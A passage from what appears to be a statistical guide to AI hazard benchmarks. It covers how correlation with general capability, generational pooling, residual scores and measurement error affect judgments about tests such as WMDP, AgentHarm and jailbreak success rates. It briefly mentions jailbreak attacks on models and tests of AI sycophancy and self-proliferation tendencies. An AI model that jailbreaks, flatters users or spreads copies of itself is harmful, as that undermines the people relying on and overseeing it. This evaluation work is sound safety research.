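Suppose hazard scores and general capability scores have an observed correlation of 0.87 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. With these reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same ability would be expected to correlate at only about 0.92, or √(0.90 × 0.95). Dividing 0.87 by this figure gives a corrected correlation of about 0.94. The correction reduces the variance in hazard scores that general capability seems to leave unexplained from 24% (1 − 0.87²) to less than 12%.

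The two reliabilities in this example are assumptions, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on them. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an older benchmark collection, and found an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks. If an evaluator used 0.74 as the hazard test's reliability, the corrected correlation would be 1.04, which is impossible. The HELM comparison covered only three models, and the two projects used different prompts and in some cases different versions of a model. A usable reliability estimate should come from repeating the hazard test on the same panel.

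The standards in the table are also unsuitable for judging a corrected correlation, because they are not corrected for measurement error. An evaluator should compare the observed correlation with them, or correct both.

### When a low correlation misleads

A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a hazard test measures something distinct, because the test may be noisy. Suppose a short cyber exercise has a reliability of 0.30 and correlates at 0.35 with a capability measure whose reliability is 0.95. That correlation counts as low by Ren and colleagues' convention, but correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises it to about 0.66.

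This possibility makes some of their other cyber results hard to interpret. On the exploit portion of CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, the correlation with capability had an absolute value of only 0.50 among chat models and 0.38 among base models. The test may measure a more specific skill than WMDP does, or it may just rank models less reliably.

Floors and ceilings have a similar effect. If most models fail every task or pass every task, the test can't rank them, and its correlation with anything else will usually be low. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgment, and its correlation with capability among chat models was only 0.467. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of their 22 models refused every request under one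 jailbreak. When they averaged over three different jailbreaks, no model was at the ceiling, and the test's correlation with AgentHarm, after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

Refusals can also hide a strong relationship. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions and counted refusals as wrong answers. The model refused 666 questions, so it could score at most 33.4%, however much it knew. Even one such score can weaken a correlation substantially. If two tests rank 20 models identically and the best model then drops to last place on one test, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

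In other cases, two influences on a hazard score cancel out. The rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is about 0.12, calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues list for 18 models. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look safe because it can't finish the task, and a strong one because it refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score and the second-lowest GPQA score. An evaluator could distinguish the two influences by recording refusals and failures separately.

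The same test can also have a high correlation in one panel and a low one in another. Ren and colleagues used jailbreaks on requests from HarmBench, a set of 410 harmful behaviors. More capable models gave in more often, but how strongly this held depended on their training:

| Jailbreak method | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 0.314 | 0.792 |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 0.428 | 0.787 |
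| Computer-generated strings added to the request | 0.284 | 0.615 |

The figures are correlations between capability and the attack success rate. Base models have no refusal training, so an attack's success probably depends mostly on whether the model can produce the harmful content. Among chat models, it also depends on how well each developer trained the model to refuse. An evaluator who looked only at chat models might conclude that the test has little to do with capability.

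Finally, a study that tests few models may miss a real relationship. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between three agent-safety tests and success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or more. They concluded that the result did not establish discriminant validity.

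### Results for newer models

Ren and colleagues' panel contained only open-weight models. In a separate analysis, they added GPT-4o, which scored well above every model in the panel. Today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the WMDP correlations may no longer hold.

The largest recent check is consistent with them. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models, including newer ones such as Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V4-flash. They grouped WMDP with a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a test of risky attitudes in AI systems. Scores for unsafe behavior on these three tests rose strongly with scores on capability tests.

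The researchers also analyzed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested how well each statistical model predicted held-back answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

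For pairs of one benchmark from WMDP's group and one capability benchmark, a single ability predicted the answers almost as well as two separate abilities, which improved AUC by only 0.016 on average. The gain was 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks, and 0.062 when a test of refusing harmful requests was paired with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones. This is only moderate evidence about WMDP, because the averages also cover the other two tests in its group.

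Tests of what a model is willing to do give a very different result. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' tendency to make dangerous choices in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. Safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest tendencies toward dangerous choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a high rating and a much weaker tendency. Such a test can measure something other than general capability and still reveal little about a model's dangerous skills.

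### Correlation and slope

The slope of the regression line, not the correlation, gives the number of points that a gain in general capability adds to the hazard score. Ren and colleagues argued that a benchmark is most open to safetywashing when its correlation and slope are both high.

In the comments on adamk and colleagues' post, a reader called nostalgebraist objected that the two are closely related. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

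slope = correlation × (standard deviation of hazard scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting either the correlation and the variance of the scores, or the slope alone. adamk, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed that variance was the more natural way to put it, and added that if scores barely vary among models of very different capability, a targeted intervention will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high.

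Suppose two hazard tests both correlate with general capability at 0.9, but scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one and 1 point on the other. A gain of one standard deviation in capability should add 18 points on the first test and 0.9 points on the second. A 10-point rise would be unremarkable on the first test, but on the second it would be strong evidence that something other than general capability had raised the score.

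A hazard test can also have a weak correlation but a steep slope. If the correlation is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 30 points, the same general gain still adds 12 points on average, although individual models will often be far from the line. An evaluator who dismissed general capability because the correlation was low would mistake a rise expected from general capability for one specific to the hazard.

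The slope also usually changes along the scale, as the ECI's formula implies. Epoch AI publishes each benchmark's curve of expected scores. To judge GPT-6 Astra's 21.5-point rise on ExploitBench, an evaluator would need that test's curve between the two models' capability levels, which can't be derived from a correlation.

Both the slope and the correlation depend on which models are tested. Another reader, shash42, pointed out in the same discussion that Ren and colleagues' correlations describe how AI has progressed so far more than they describe the benchmarks. Capable models may also have had more safety work, and a researcher could lower a correlation by choosing models that had received a lot. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability could change sign. adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the models and might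 not persist, and thought the method makes most sense within a single class or family of models. Ren and colleagues' chat models came from several families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and this spread probably raised the correlations.

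## Comparing models within and across generations

In a panel of models released over several years, the newer models score higher than the older ones on both the hazard test and the general tests. This produces a strong correlation between the tests, even if the two skills are unrelated among models released at the same time.

### How pooling years inflates a correlation

Suppose we test three generations of models, with four models in each. A generation is a group of models released in the same period with broadly similar training methods and scale. The three generations average 40, 60 and 80 on the general capability test and 30, 50 and 70 on the hazard test. Each model scores 4 points above or below its generation's average on each test, and each generation has one model for each of the four possible combinations.

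| Generation | Models (general score, hazard score) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (36, 26), (36, 34), (44, 26), (44, 34) | 0 |
| 2 | (56, 46), (56, 54), (64, 46), (64, 54) | 0 |
| 3 | (76, 66), (76, 74), (84, 66), (84, 74) | 0 |
| All 12 models | | 0.94 |

Within a generation, a model's general score does not predict its hazard score. Across all 12 models, however, general capability seems to explain 89% of the variance in hazard scores. The relationship is barely weaker when the models are ranked, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

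When two tests have the same spread and their averages rise in step, the pooled correlation is:

pooled correlation = (*B* + *r* × *W*) / (*B* + *W*)

*B* is the variance of the generation averages (267 here), *W* is the variance within generations (16), and *r* is the correlation within generations. The pooled correlation would be 1 if *r* were 1, and it would still be 0.89 if *r* were −1, with the more capable models in each generation always having the lower hazard scores. An evaluator can therefore learn almost nothing from a pooled correlation of 0.94 about how the two skills relate among models of the same generation.

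Researchers who study human aging have the same problem. Eyesight and memory both tend to decline with age, so they will correlate in a sample of people aged 30 to 90, even if the people who lose their sight fastest are not the ones who lose their memory fastest. *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data* (Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman, 2006) shows with algebra and a simulation that average differences between ages can produce such correlations by themselves, and recommends studying narrow age groups instead.

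Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own benchmark correlations because models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Its time-horizon data, from the evaluation organization METR, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In a newsletter, Epoch AI adds that wide date ranges help explain some high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, even though current models do differ on these tests. The warning also applies to the medians of 0.68 and 0.79 used as standards for judging a hazard test. A hazard test run only on recent models will probably fall below those medians simply because the models' release dates are close together.

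Differences in model size can distort a correlation too. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open-weight models. Across 4,576 models, scores on a competition math test and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a rank correlation of about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of sizes, but size can't be the whole explanation, because controlling for it within the subset left the correlation at about −0.63. They suspect the selection of models or differences in training style also contributed.

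A pooled correlation is still useful for forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a system that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. They tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.8 points. In the three-generation example, an error of that size would be small compared with the 20-point rise between generations, but too large for ranking models within a generation, because their scores are only 4 points from the generation's average.

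### Removing the time trend

The simplest remedy is to correlate scores only among models from one release window. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, recommends such comparisons for buyers choosing among current models. The window has to be quite short. Suppose the generations in the example are a year apart, models come out steadily, and both averages climb smoothly. Two unrelated skills would then correlate at about 0.68 in a 12-month window, 0.34 in six months and 0.12 in three.

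Short windows contain few models, though. With eight models, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues' trade-off across seven models disappeared with 18, which shows how misleading such small samples can be. A short window also doesn't control for model size. If it includes both flagship models and their smaller, cheaper versions, the gap between them can inflate the correlation just as a gap of several years would.

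An evaluator can use more models by subtracting each generation's average from its models' scores on both tests and then pooling the differences. In the example, this gives the correct correlation of zero. Estimating three averages reduces precision slightly, so the 12 models give about as much precision as ten from a single generation. A bigger drawback is that the evaluator has to decide where one generation ends and the next begins. The method also assumes that the two skills are related in the same way in every generation, which the evaluator should check by examining each generation separately.

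Another option is to correlate the changes from each model to its successor. For example, an evaluator could pair the gain in general capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with the gain on a cyber test, then do the same for other developers' models. The correlation ignores the average gain and depends on whether the models that gained most in general capability also gained most on the hazard test.

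*Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* (Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues, 2014) did something similar with people, following a group born in 1936 from age 70 to 73 and examining how changes in different mental abilities were related. Everyone in the study had the same three years to change, whereas AI developers release successors at irregular intervals. A model released after a year will usually have gained more on every test than one released after three months, so elapsed time will again make gains on different tests rise together. Dividing each gain by the number of months between releases helps correct for this.

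Score changes are also noisy, because each one contains the random error of two scores. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill, developers' true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the random error in each score also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The observed gains on the two tests would correlate at only 9/(9 + 18), or 0.33.

Finally, the evaluator can keep the whole panel and include release date in the regression:

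hazard score = *a* + *b* × general score + *c* × release date

In the example, leaving out the date gives a slope *b* of 0.94. Including the date, counted in generations, lowers *b* to 0 and gives a *c* of 20 points per generation.

Zhu applied a version of this adjustment to 96 entries on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, each with scores on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the entries' first-factor scores. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be large or nonexistent.

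Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because newer models are better. If a new training method improved both programming and exploit writing, the two gains would be evidence that the skills are linked, and the adjustment would discard much of that evidence. The hazard test would then look more distinct from general capability than it is.

The regression also depends on how the evaluator represents time. If progress comes in jumps, a straight line will leave part of the trend in the data. Aging researchers have argued about a similar problem. *Correct identification and explanation of age-related changes are always possible*, Molenaar's reply to Hofer and Sliwinski, objected that their models defined time ambiguously. His simulations suggested that researchers can identify the true sources of age-related differences even in mixed-age samples. That is encouraging for evaluators who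 want to keep a wide panel, but the right time variable is less obvious for AI models than for people, because a developer may finish training a model months before releasing it.

### When the window is too narrow

Narrowing the panel can cause the opposite error, making two tests of the same thing appear unrelated. When models differ little in true ability, random error makes up a larger share of the variation in their scores. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

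Suppose again that two tests measure the same skill, each with a random error of 3 points. In a wide panel, where true ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, the tests will correlate at 225/(225 + 9), or 0.96. In a narrow window, where the standard deviation is 3 points, they will correlate at 9/(9 + 9), or 0.50. Someone applying the usual standards to the 0.50 would conclude that the hazard test is fairly distinct from the general one, even though the two are interchangeable.

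Spearman's correction for measurement error solves this problem only if the reliabilities come from the same narrow window. The observed correlation and each test's reliability there are both 0.50, so the corrected correlation is 0.50/√(0.50 × 0.50), or 1. An evaluator who used the wide panel's reliability of 0.96 would get 0.52 and leave most of the error uncorrected.

The zero correlations in the three-generation example could be misleading for the same reason. A 40-task test like Cybench can have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 8 points, so the 4-point differences within each generation might be entirely error. In that case, the general score would not predict the hazard score even if both tests measured the same skill. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, is a real example of a narrow release window. Epoch AI's data for it cover only models released since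 December 2024, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks might rank some of these models differently. Such differences could come from specialized skills or from error, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two.

It makes sense to report the pooled and within-generation correlations together, with the standard deviation of general scores in each panel. An evaluator would expect a high pooled correlation and a low within-generation one either from unrelated skills or from noisy tests of a single skill. If the within-generation correlation stays low after correction for measurement error, unrelated skills become the better explanation.

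### Models from the same developer

A panel may contain less information than one would expect from the number of models, because leaderboards often list one model several times, once for each setting of how long it reasons before answering. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep only one row per model, because near-duplicates would make the patterns in the table reflect repeated measurement. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness used each model's best score across settings. Keeping one row per model can change results considerably. When Zhu did so, the table shrank only from 96 rows to 89, but the drop after adjusting for release date grew from 14.9 points to 24.1.

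Different models from one developer aren't independent data points. If five Claude models all beat their predicted scores on a cyber test, that is closer to one piece of evidence about Anthropic's training than to five about the test.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of cases:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number per developer, and ρ measures how similar one developer's models are in what they contribute to the correlation. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than any other models and 1 if they are identical. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models from eight developers, or 3.25 per developer. If ρ were 0.5, their panel would be equivalent to about 12 independent models, and the 95% interval for a rank correlation of 0.9 would run from 0.60 to 0.98 instead of from 0.76 to 0.96. The equivalent number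 would actually be lower still, because the formula assumes the same number of models from each developer and eight of the 26 were versions of Qwen-1.5.

ρ is hard to know in advance, so it is better to resample whole developers, as Desai and colleagues did with model families, and take the middle 95% of the resulting correlations as the interval. Comparing the width of this interval with that of the one from resampling individual models gives the effective number of models. If the developer interval is 1.5 times as wide, 26 models count as 26 / 1.5², or about 12.

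Desai and colleagues grouped models into 31 families, which are narrower than developers. GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 count as separate families, although all three come from OpenAI. Epoch AI's finding that a developer's models share a profile suggests that Desai and colleagues' intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Resampling by developer reduces this risk, but it too becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten developers. A useful extra check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the correlation changes much.

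### How the general factor changed from 2019 to 2025

Even with careful sampling, a correlation from one period may not hold in the next. Krakauer studied this using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, with scores for 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For the 22 models with complete scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, two math tests and a programming test), Krakauer ran a separate principal component analysis in each of four periods.

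| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the share peaked because every developer was taking the same approach, training larger models on more data. It then fell because they began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

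The first and last periods contain too few models to support this account. With three models, the first component must account for at least half of the variance, whatever the scores are. Krakauer's simulations imply that unrelated scores for seven models would produce a share as high as the last period's 64% about one time in 20, and more often with only four models. Krakauer also reports never confirming a second factor and having too few models in the last period to test for one.

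The drop between the two middle periods is better evidence. Each period has seven models, and with GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. But range restriction might explain part of this fall, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%, leaving less room for models to differ.

Krakauer's results also show how pooling models can hide a change. When Krakauer added models to a single panel in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks never fell below 90%, because the gap between early and late models outweighed other differences. In the pooled five-benchmark data, removing a linear trend in release date reduced the share only from 90% to 77%, so the general factor isn't just a by-product of time.

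Other evidence on whether the general factor is weakening is mixed. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and examined them 500 at a time. They estimated how many independent dimensions the six benchmarks measured, on a scale from 1 to 6. The estimate fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. This is consistent with specialization among the best models, but it doesn't directly show a change over time because Sha and Zhao sorted models by score, not date. Desai and colleagues' main results, by contrast, mostly held before and after October 2024.

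If the general factor is weakening, general capability will predict hazard scores less well among current models than pooled correlations suggest. Evaluators should then fit their predictions to recent models and refit them often. They should also expect larger gaps between predicted and actual scores, many of them unrelated to hazards. For example, removing the first component from Krakauer's data left a split between hard reasoning tests and tests of routine arithmetic and coding, and a cyber test could easily pick up those routine skills. If the general factor strengthened instead, current models would rank almost the same way on every test. A hazard test would then need to be very precise to add information, but a clear departure from a model's predicted score would be stronger evidence of a hazard-specific skill.

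## Computing residual scores and testing their reliability

A correlation describes a whole panel, but an evaluator often has to judge one model, and wants to know whether it did better on the hazard test than its general capability would predict. The model's residual score measures that gap. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Convert the hazard scores to a scale that doesn't bend near 0% and 100%.
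2. Fit a line that predicts the converted score from the general capability measure.
3. Subtract each model's predicted score from its actual score.
4. Work out how far chance could have moved the result.

### Choosing a scale

Raw percentages are fine for a toy example but misleading near the top and bottom of a real test's scale. Epoch AI publishes models' ECIs and their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. GPT-4 Turbo's ECI is 12 points higher than Llama 3.1-8B's, but it scores only 7%, compared with 3%. OpenAI's o1 is another 13 points higher and scores 73%. GPT-5 is 5.5 points above GPT-5 mini but scores only 91%, compared with 87%. A straight line fits this S-shaped curve poorly, so some models would get large residuals merely because of where they are on the curve.

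The logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), straightens the curve. If a hazard test follows the ECI's formula, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

which is a straight line in the model's capability *C*. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts about as much as going from 88% to 95%.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit. The usual fix is to add half a task to both the passes and the failures, so that 40 passes out of 40 becomes ln(40.5/0.5), or 4.4. On a quiz with four options per question, the evaluator should first correct for guessing by calculating (*p* − 0.25)/0.75, which turns a score of 40% into 20%. An evaluator who has the answers to individual tasks can instead use item response theory to estimate each model's latent ability on the hazard test.

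Both scales assume a particular curve shape. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the logistic curve is a convention, that other curves can fit benchmark data equally well, and that the choice of curve determines how large the gap between two scores appears. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them. Because a residual is a distance, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with ranks and distrust any large residual that disappears in the rank version.

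### A worked example

Suppose six models have taken a hazard test with 100 tasks. The fitted line is predicted logit = 0.218 × (ECI − 140) − 0.01.

| Model | ECI | Hazard score | Predicted score | Gap in points | Residual in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 130 | 10% | 10% | 0 | −0.01 |
| U | 134 | 20% | 21% | −1 | −0.07 |
| V | 138 | 45% | 39% | +6 | +0.24 |
| W | 142 | 50% | 61% | −11 | −0.43 |
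| X | 146 | 85% | 79% | +6 | +0.44 |
| Y | 150 | 88% | 90% | −2 | −0.18 |

Models V and X both score 6 percentage points above their predictions, but X's residual is nearly twice as large because X is near the ceiling, where 6 points are harder to gain. Model Y has the highest hazard score and a negative residual. It may well be the most dangerous of the six, but general capability is enough to explain its score.

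Model X looks like the one with extra hazard skill, so its residual needs the closest check. Its own score helped pull the line upward, which makes the residual too small. Fitting the line to the other five models lowers X's predicted score from 79% to 75% and raises its residual from 0.44 to 0.62. However, the 95% prediction interval from those five models for a new model at X's ECI runs from about 54% to 89%. X's score of 85% falls inside that interval, so it is not unusual for this panel.

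That interval is wide mainly because there are only five models. It also treats the models as independent, so with a real panel the evaluator should resample whole developers, as they would for a correlation.

X's residual might also change if X were tested again. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of tasks. For X this is 0.28, so the 95% margin is ±0.55, which is larger than the original residual. X's ECI is also uncertain, and an error of two points would shift the predicted logit by about 0.4.

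### What remains of the raw score

Subtracting the prediction leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with general capability but still correlated with the hazard scores. If hazard scores and general capability correlate at *r*, the residuals correlate with the hazard scores at √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.49 when *r* is 0.87 and 0.87 when *r* is 0.50. So when general capability predicts hazard scores poorly, the residuals are largely the original hazard scores.

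*Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Alzheimer's research. Researchers predict people's memory from the size of a brain region and treat a positive residual as resilience. Among 839 people, memory correlated at 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, and the residual correlated at 0.83 with memory. When the residual predicted memory loss, researchers could not tell whether resilience or memory itself was responsible.

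Elman and colleagues recommend putting the original variables into one model instead of calculating residuals first. An evaluator who wants to predict an outcome, such as how much a model helps people in a realistic attack exercise, would include both the hazard score and the general score in the regression. The hazard score then gets the same coefficient as the residual would have had by itself, and readers can more easily see that this coefficient describes the hazard score with general capability held constant. Any improvement in prediction over general capability alone is the test's incremental validity.

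### Partial correlation

Two hazard tests of the same skill should agree about which models have high residuals. Partial correlation measures this agreement. For hazard tests 1 and 2 and general measure *g*, it is:

partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*g* × *r*₂*g*) / √((1 − *r*₁*g*²)(1 − *r*₂*g*²))

The partial correlation between two tests, controlling for general capability, equals the ordinary correlation between their residuals. Suppose two cyber tests correlate with each other at 0.85. If each correlates with general capability at 0.80, the partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.58. If each correlates with general capability at 0.90, it is only 0.21. The 0.85 correlation is therefore good evidence of something beyond general capability in the first case, but weak evidence in the second.

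Squaring the partial correlation of 0.58 gives 0.34. A squared partial correlation is a share of the variance that remains after the adjustment, not of the total (*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*). General capability explains 64% of the variance in each cyber test, so the second test explains 34% of the other 36%, or about 12% of the total.

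Using ranks avoids the choice of scale. The evaluator ranks the models on all three measures, regresses each of the two hazard ranks on the general capability rank, and correlates the two sets of residuals.

### The bifactor model

A bifactor model estimates general and specific abilities together from answers to individual tasks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used this form:

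chance of a correct answer = σ(*a*₀θ₀ + *a*ₖθₖ − *b*)

θ₀ is the model's general ability, θₖ is its ability specific to benchmark *k*, and *b* is the item's difficulty. The weights *a*₀ and *a*ₖ say how much each ability matters for that item. The specific abilities are uncorrelated with the general one, so θₖ plays the part of a residual score. Suppose a cyber task has weights of 1.5 and 0.8 and a difficulty of 1. A model with a general ability of 1 and an average cyber-specific ability of 0 has a 62% chance of solving it. Raising the cyber-specific ability to 1 raises the chance to 79%.

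Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on data from more than 4,000 open-weight models and six ordinary benchmarks. The bifactor model predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, versus 0.90 for a single general factor. A model with six unrelated factors also reached 0.95, but it fit the correlations between benchmarks less well. Kearns describes a related design that Ilić and Gignac had settled on, which combined a general factor that influenced every benchmark with one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

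The specific factors differed considerably in what affected them. Larger models did reliably better on the general factor, but size had almost no stable effect on the factor for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Models set up for chat did much better on the factor for IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and this effect was very stable. A factor like this in a hazard test would pass a stability check, but passing wouldn't show whether the factor had anything to do with hazard.

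Hardy and colleagues also assigned the items to benchmarks at random, and flexible factor models still fit well. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that "cyber items" form a real group. An evaluator should shuffle the hazard items among the general ones, refit the model, and check that the real grouping fits clearly better.

The main obstacle is the number of models required. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many academic subjects. That was too few models to test a factor structure directly. After removing the general factor, the study found that questions from the same subject were barely more correlated than questions from different subjects. Simulations suggested that it would probably have detected subject factors that correlated at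 0.8 or less, but could have missed less distinct ones.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found more variety, with models' rankings close to their general ranking in most subjects but substantially different in a smaller group. A new hazard test therefore can't be assumed to follow the general ranking or to depart from it. With a few dozen models, residuals and partial correlations are usually the practical way to check.

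### The reliability of a residual score

A reliable hazard test can produce unreliable residuals. Set the variance of the hazard scores to 1 and let *R* be their reliability, so that *R* is real variance and 1 − *R* is error. Assume for now that the general measure has no error. It then explains *r*² of the variance, all of it real. The subtraction leaves 1 − *r*² in total, of which *R* − *r*² is real, while all of the original error is still there. Therefore:

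residual reliability = (*R* − *r*²) / (1 − *r*²)

With a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.87, the residual reliability is 0.143/0.243, or about 0.59. If the correlation is 0.92, it falls to about 0.35.

| Reliability of hazard score | *r* = 0.70 | *r* = 0.87 | *r* = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.18 | impossible |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The "impossible" entry would require general capability to explain more of the variance in hazard scores than the test measures reliably. An evaluator who gets this result has either underestimated the reliability or, in a small panel, overestimated the correlation. Both figures should come from the same panel, since a narrower panel lowers them.

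Residual reliability is also the share of a residual that should recur, on average, in a second run. If a model scores 10 points above its prediction, the best guess for the next run is about 6 points above if the residual reliability is 0.59, and 3.5 points above if it is 0.35. The largest residual in a panel is usually partly due to luck, so evaluators should shrink residuals in this way before reporting them.

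Difference scores, which subtract one noisy score from another, have a similar weakness. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, timed 178 students who had to count the digits on a screen while ignoring what the digits were, for example answering "three" to 222. To measure how much conflicting digits slowed each student, they subtracted the student's average reaction time on easier trials from the time on trials with conflicting digits. They warn that such difference scores tend to be much less reliable than the scores they are computed from, so they also computed regression residuals. But by the formula above, residuals can lose reliability in the same way.

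More tasks would help. If a test becomes *k* times as long with tasks of the same kind, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts its new reliability:

new reliability = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

Under the formula, raising the reliability of residuals from 0.59 to 0.80 would take about 2.8 times as many tasks, so a 40-task cyber test would need about 110. Repeating the same 40 tasks would reduce run-to-run noise but would not test whether the residual holds for other tasks.

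The bifactor model has its own version of residual reliability, a coefficient called omega for a subscale. *The Intolerance of Uncertainty Inventory*, a study of an anxiety questionnaire, describes it as the subscale's reliability after removing the general factor's variance. It is usually lower than the subscale's ordinary reliability, for the same reason.

### When the general measure has errors

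Noise can hide a real hazard-specific signal, but errors in the general capability measure can also create a false one.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with a simulation of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

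For hazard tests, suppose that two tests and the general measure all reflect general capability and nothing else, and that each has a reliability of 0.90. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.90, and the partial correlation between the hazard tests is:

(0.90 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.09/0.19 = 0.47

An evaluator with 26 models would usually call this statistically significant and conclude that the tests measure a shared dangerous skill, even though the data were constructed without one. About nine-tenths of the false agreement comes from subtracting the same error twice. A model that scores too low on the general tests by chance also gets a predicted score that is too low, so it beats the prediction on both hazard tests. The rest arises because errors in the general measure flatten the regression line, which leaves some general capability in the residuals.

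Repeating the hazard test would not expose the mistake. The formula for residual reliability assumes an error-free general measure, so it also gives 0.47 here, and two runs adjusted with the same general score would agree to that extent. The evaluator would have a fairly stable residual that contains no hazard-specific signal.

A larger panel makes a false correlation look more certain. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, two measures of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, both appeared to contribute separately to an outcome more than 65% of the time once the sample reached 300.

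### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to correct the partial correlation for the general measure's reliability, *R*₉:

corrected partial correlation = (*R*₉*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*g* × *r*₂*g*) / √((*R*₉ − *r*₁*g*²)(*R*₉ − *r*₂*g*²))

In the example with no hazard-specific signal, the correction gives (0.81 − 0.81)/(0.90 − 0.81), which is zero, as it should be.

Evaluators seldom know the reliability of the general capability measure precisely, so Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values and seeing where the conclusion changes. For the two cyber tests that correlated at 0.85 with each other and at 0.80 with general capability, the partial correlation is 0.58 if the general measure is perfectly reliable, 0.48 if its reliability is 0.90, and 0.25 if it is 0.80. The partial correlation reaches zero when the reliability is about 0.75. An evaluator who is confident that the reliability is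 higher than that can reasonably conclude that the tests share something besides general capability.

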